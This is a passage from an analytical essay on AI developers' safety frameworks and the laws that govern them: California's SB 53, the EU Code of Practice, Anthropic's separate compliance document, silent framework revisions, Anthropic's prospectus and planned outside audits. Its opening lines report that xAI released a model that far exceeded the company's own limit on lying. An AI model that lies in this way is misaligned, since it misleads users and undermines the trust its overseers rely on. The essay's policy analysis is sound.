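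Musk also founded the AI company xAI, which explained none of its framework revisions and released a model that far exceeded the company's own limit on lying. Two companies are too few to prove much, but they raise the possibility that a company's track record depends more on who controls it than on the company itself. If so, readers should trust the old record less after a change of control, even if the policy's wording stays the same.

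## Whether legal force changes what companies write

The large platforms cut their commitments under the EU's disinformation code just as a law was about to give the code more force. AI safety frameworks now have legal force too. A California law has applied to them since 1 January 2026, and the EU has been able to fine AI developers since August. Anthropic responded by writing a second document for regulators and keeping its original policy voluntary.

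### The duties and the penalties

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places the main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using over 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework covering ten topics, comply with it, and review it at least once a year. If they make a "material modification" to the framework, they must publish the new text and a justification within thirty days.

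Legislators left nearly all of a framework's content to the company. The framework has to describe how the company defines its capability thresholds, but the law sets no threshold itself and doesn't require a company to hold back a model that crosses one. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills by the think tank CSIS, found that the stricter bills failed and the ones that became law matched what the industry already did.

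The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code goes further than SB 53 on revisions. According to Zhu's summary, companies that sign it must include a changelog with each framework update, explaining how and why the framework changed, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Gallagher groups it with SB 53 because both laws make companies publish frameworks and follow them.

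SB 53 carries much smaller penalties than the AI Act. Under SB 53 a company pays at most $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so the maximum fine for one violation is about eight minutes' revenue. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be roughly $2 billion for a company earning at that rate.

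Enforcement also depends on detecting violations. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law protects employees who work on severe risks if they report a violation. But their reports are exempt from public records requests, and the attorney general's annual summaries of them, which start in 2027, will be anonymised, so outsiders may learn that someone reported a violation but not at which company.

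Some of the frameworks would be hard for even a determined regulator to enforce. Stelling and colleagues concluded that they work better as tools for a company's own risk management than for holding it accountable, partly because discretionary wording limits what a regulator can verify. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the best-known accusation under SB 53 so far, centered on an ambiguous clause, and the attorney general's office wouldn't say whether it was investigating.

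The published texts point to another possible violation. xAI said its December 2025 framework complied with SB 53, and it replaced that framework on 30 June 2026. Zhu counted 44 material changes between the two and found no explanation for any of them. xAI may have published a justification that Zhu missed, but the law requires companies to publish such justifications "clearly and conspicuously". If xAI published none, it appears to have missed the thirty-day deadline.

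### When companies follow through on promises to police themselves

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel tested how legal pressure affects voluntary commitments. They studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to policing their own compliance with environmental law, and Short and Toffel examined which of those facilities then improved.

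Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Short and Toffel's explanation is that many organisations have their own reasons to comply, which heavy-handed threats can undermine. Facilities with a history of poor compliance were less likely to follow through, as the track-record view would predict. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

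If AI companies respond as the factories did, SB 53 emphasizes the wrong thing, because it adds a threat but very little surveillance. The EU's approach is stronger here, since its AI Office receives every update and can ask for more information. But the comparison makes both laws look better than they are. The factories were promising to obey pollution limits set by the government, and an inspector could measure what came out of the chimney. An AI company mostly sets its own limits, so close surveillance might only confirm that it had kept an easy promise.

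### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025 and cited its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of the practices the law would formalise. But to comply with SB 53 and other regulations, it published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, on 19 December.

Anthropic said the older policy would remain voluntary and describe best practice, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements". A reasonable argument for this is that lawyers would remove the ambitious sentences from a policy if every sentence could lead to a fine. Keeping the legal document separate leaves the company free to aim higher in the voluntary one.

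Critics think Anthropic used that freedom to promise less. Gallagher calls the Compliance Framework "significantly thinner" and says it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Nathan Calvin of Encode complained in October 2026 that the framework has no binding provisions on models Anthropic uses only internally. SB 53 requires a framework to cover internal use, but the company only has to describe its approach.

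According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei replied to Calvin by defending the Compliance Framework and the rewrite of the voluntary policy as necessary for flexibility. He also said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. Flexibility is a good reason not to write a technical standard into law, but a weaker reason for a company to keep its detailed promises out of the document that the law enforces, since SB 53 lets companies revise that document whenever they like, as long as they explain why.

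The split matters most when Anthropic changes a commitment. Anthropic had praised SB 53 for preventing companies from quietly abandoning their safety practices. Two months later, it dropped its promise to pause. It did so openly, but the promise was in the voluntary policy, so on Anthropic's reading the law did not require it to justify the change.

That reading may be wrong. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The Responsible Scaling Policy fits that definition fairly well, and a court might not let a company choose which of its documents counts. The law also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, wherever those statements appear. Anthropic could therefore break the law by misdescribing its safeguards in the voluntary policy, although the law exempts reasonable statements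 made in good faith.

### One commitment in both documents

Zhu's appendix includes a commitment on security audits that was in version 2.2 of the voluntary policy and now appears only in the Compliance Framework.

| | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025) | Frontier Compliance Framework 2 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Anthropic will "develop plans to" audit its security and expects the audits to include certain checks | Security controls "are regularly tested and independently reviewed" |
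| Audits | Independent validation of threat models and risk assessments; an audit of a sample of controls | Third-party risk assessments |
| Simulated attacks | Periodic, broad, independent tests by renowned experts | Penetration testing and practice exercises for responding to incidents |
| Use of the findings | Shared with management, along with progress on fixing problems | Used to strengthen security |

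The legal version is vaguer, as critics say. An outsider could check whether a renowned expert had tested Anthropic's defences, but "independently reviewed" covers almost anything. But the legal version describes the reviews as current practice, while the older one only promised plans. If Anthropic stopped testing its controls, it would therefore violate the legal version more clearly, and the attorney general could sue.

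Anthropic also revises the legal document to follow the voluntary one. Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and on 24 July Anthropic changed the Compliance Framework's threshold for automated research to match. In March it had revised the risk tiers in all four of the framework's categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". That probably counts as a justification under SB 53, but readers can't tell from it whether the tiers became stricter. They can't compare the versions either, because Anthropic has withdrawn the earlier ones.

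OpenAI also has a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI published it about thirteen months after version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, which would be around May 2026. Having two documents is a problem only if the legally binding one promises less. One could check whether OpenAI's main promises in the Preparedness Framework, such as halting development of a model that reaches the Critical threshold, also appear in the newer document. The answer could affect disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, because the Midas Project based its accusation on the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI now treats the newer document as its framework under SB 53, breaking a promise that appears only in the older one might not violate the law.

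### Revisions before and after SB 53

Zhu compared the silent revision rate, the share of material changes that companies left out of their own accounts of what changed, before and after SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. On the strict reading, the rate was 60% in the three revisions before that date (92 of 153 changes) and 67% in the five after it (160 of 239). On the lenient reading, it rose from 23% to 35%. The share of changes that weakened a commitment fell from 78% to 72%.

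The data don't establish that the law made companies less open. Even if every change were independent, a gap as large as the one between 60% and 67% would arise by chance about one time in six, and changes within a single revision aren't independent. The two groups also contain different companies. Meta, Microsoft and Naver appear only after the law, and all three left out a lot.

Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both groups. Their combined rate was 61% before the law and 63% after it. Anthropic's rate got worse and DeepMind's improved. So the rise comes almost entirely from which companies happened to revise their frameworks in 2026. xAI is missing from both figures because it explained none of its changes. Counting them all as silent would give 69% before and 72% after.

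The comparison counts against a more hopeful claim that requiring companies to justify revisions would make them describe those revisions properly. There is no sign of this in the first eight months, although companies may still be learning what regulators expect.

Individual edits give better evidence of the law's influence. Microsoft cited regulatory obligations when it moved its framework reviews from every six months to every twelve. SB 53 and the EU Code both require a review once a year, so a legal minimum appears to have replaced a stricter voluntary promise.

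Regulation can also lead companies to add text. In March 2026 Anthropic added tiers for harmful manipulation to its Compliance Framework, probably because the EU Code lists manipulation among the risks that developers must assess.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic also has to answer to investors for what it writes in its prospectus. It filed the first version, *Form S-1* (2026), on 26 October. In it, the company warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*.

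That is a stark warning to give potential investors, but such warnings protect the company, because investors can hardly complain later about a danger that the prospectus described. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic wrote very little about the risks to everyone else. He wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public.

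Mowshowitz read the filing closely and thought Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company. In his view, the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He also took the filing to mean that Anthropic would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

The company's conduct soon looked more cautious than that. On 19 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported that, according to the prospectus, Anthropic had delayed training a new model to protect its weights from theft. Eleven days later, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks for security and alignment. This may well be the same delay, in which case Anthropic told investors about it before it told the public.

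A prospectus is therefore better evidence of what a company has done than of what it will do. Anthropic would take a serious legal risk by inventing a delay in training in a prospectus, and a much smaller one by doing so in a blog post. A prospectus's warnings about the future are closer to "we may" clauses, since they describe possibilities without committing the company to anything.

One of those warnings could still make safety commitments easier to keep. Anthropic told investors that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and reduce its revenue growth. Hermle and Leicht had argued that investors wouldn't fund a company that put safety ahead of returns. People who buy shares after reading this warning will have a weaker case against the company if it later delays a profitable model.

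Outside shareholders will also have few votes. Anthropic's founders will hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company will elect most of the board. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, thinks investors should test whether the people who can pause a release would still have that authority after a missed revenue target. Outside shareholders couldn't easily remove that authority, but the founders also own stock, and nobody has seen how they behave when its price is falling.

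### A duty to list every change

Zhu mainly proposes that the law require developers to list each material change to a commitment and state its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. At present, developers must give reasons or describe how the framework changed, and a company can satisfy these duties with a line like Microsoft's "Adjusting the update cadence". Under Zhu's rule, it would have to write that reviews had gone from every six months to every twelve.

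The duty would take companies little work, since whoever edits a framework already knows the old text. It could also make the existing ban on misleading statements more useful. A vague changelog is hard to call false, but if a company publishes a list of material changes, describes it as complete, and leaves one out, anyone with both versions can show the omission.

Zhu writes that a redline would satisfy the duty mechanically. That seems too generous, because a redline doesn't show which edits are material or whether they strengthen or weaken the commitment. Zhu acknowledges that companies might comply in form only, by burying the important edits among corrections to dates and spelling. A regulator would need to ask for both the redline and a list of the material edits, with the direction of each.

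Companies would also decide which changes were material, because SB 53 doesn't define the term. A company could remove a numerical threshold, call the change a clarification, and leave it off the list. In Europe, the AI Office could check for this now, because it receives every update from the companies that signed the Code and could count the changes itself and compare them with the changelogs.

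### What auditors could find

Outside auditors may soon see information that no changelog contains. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had made a voluntary agreement with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

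An auditor with access to internal records could settle questions that outsiders have argued about for months. For example, Google says it ran extra safety tests on its updated Deep Think, and the test dates would show whether it ran them before the launch. Auditors could also find cases where companies kept a promise without telling anyone, which the public record almost never shows.

How much the public learns will depend on whether the auditors publish their findings and what standards they audit against. Gallagher expects that Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its own Compliance Framework, because it designed the framework to be easy to pass. She prefers the system in accounting, where an independent board writes the standards under a federal regulator's supervision. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards,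 and that SB 53 is arguably better because it doesn't try to define them.

The White House standards may not settle that argument, since they concern internal controls, the procedures a company uses to make sure it follows its own rules. Good controls would narrow the gap between policy and practice, but they wouldn't show whether a capability threshold was set at the right level.

Auditors will also need the old texts. Zhu points out that an auditor who works only from the current framework accepts every earlier unannounced change as part of the baseline. The companies can also edit their frameworks before the audits begin, as the platforms did before audits under the EU disinformation code. Comparing the versions in force on 3 December with the ones the auditors receive would show any such edits.
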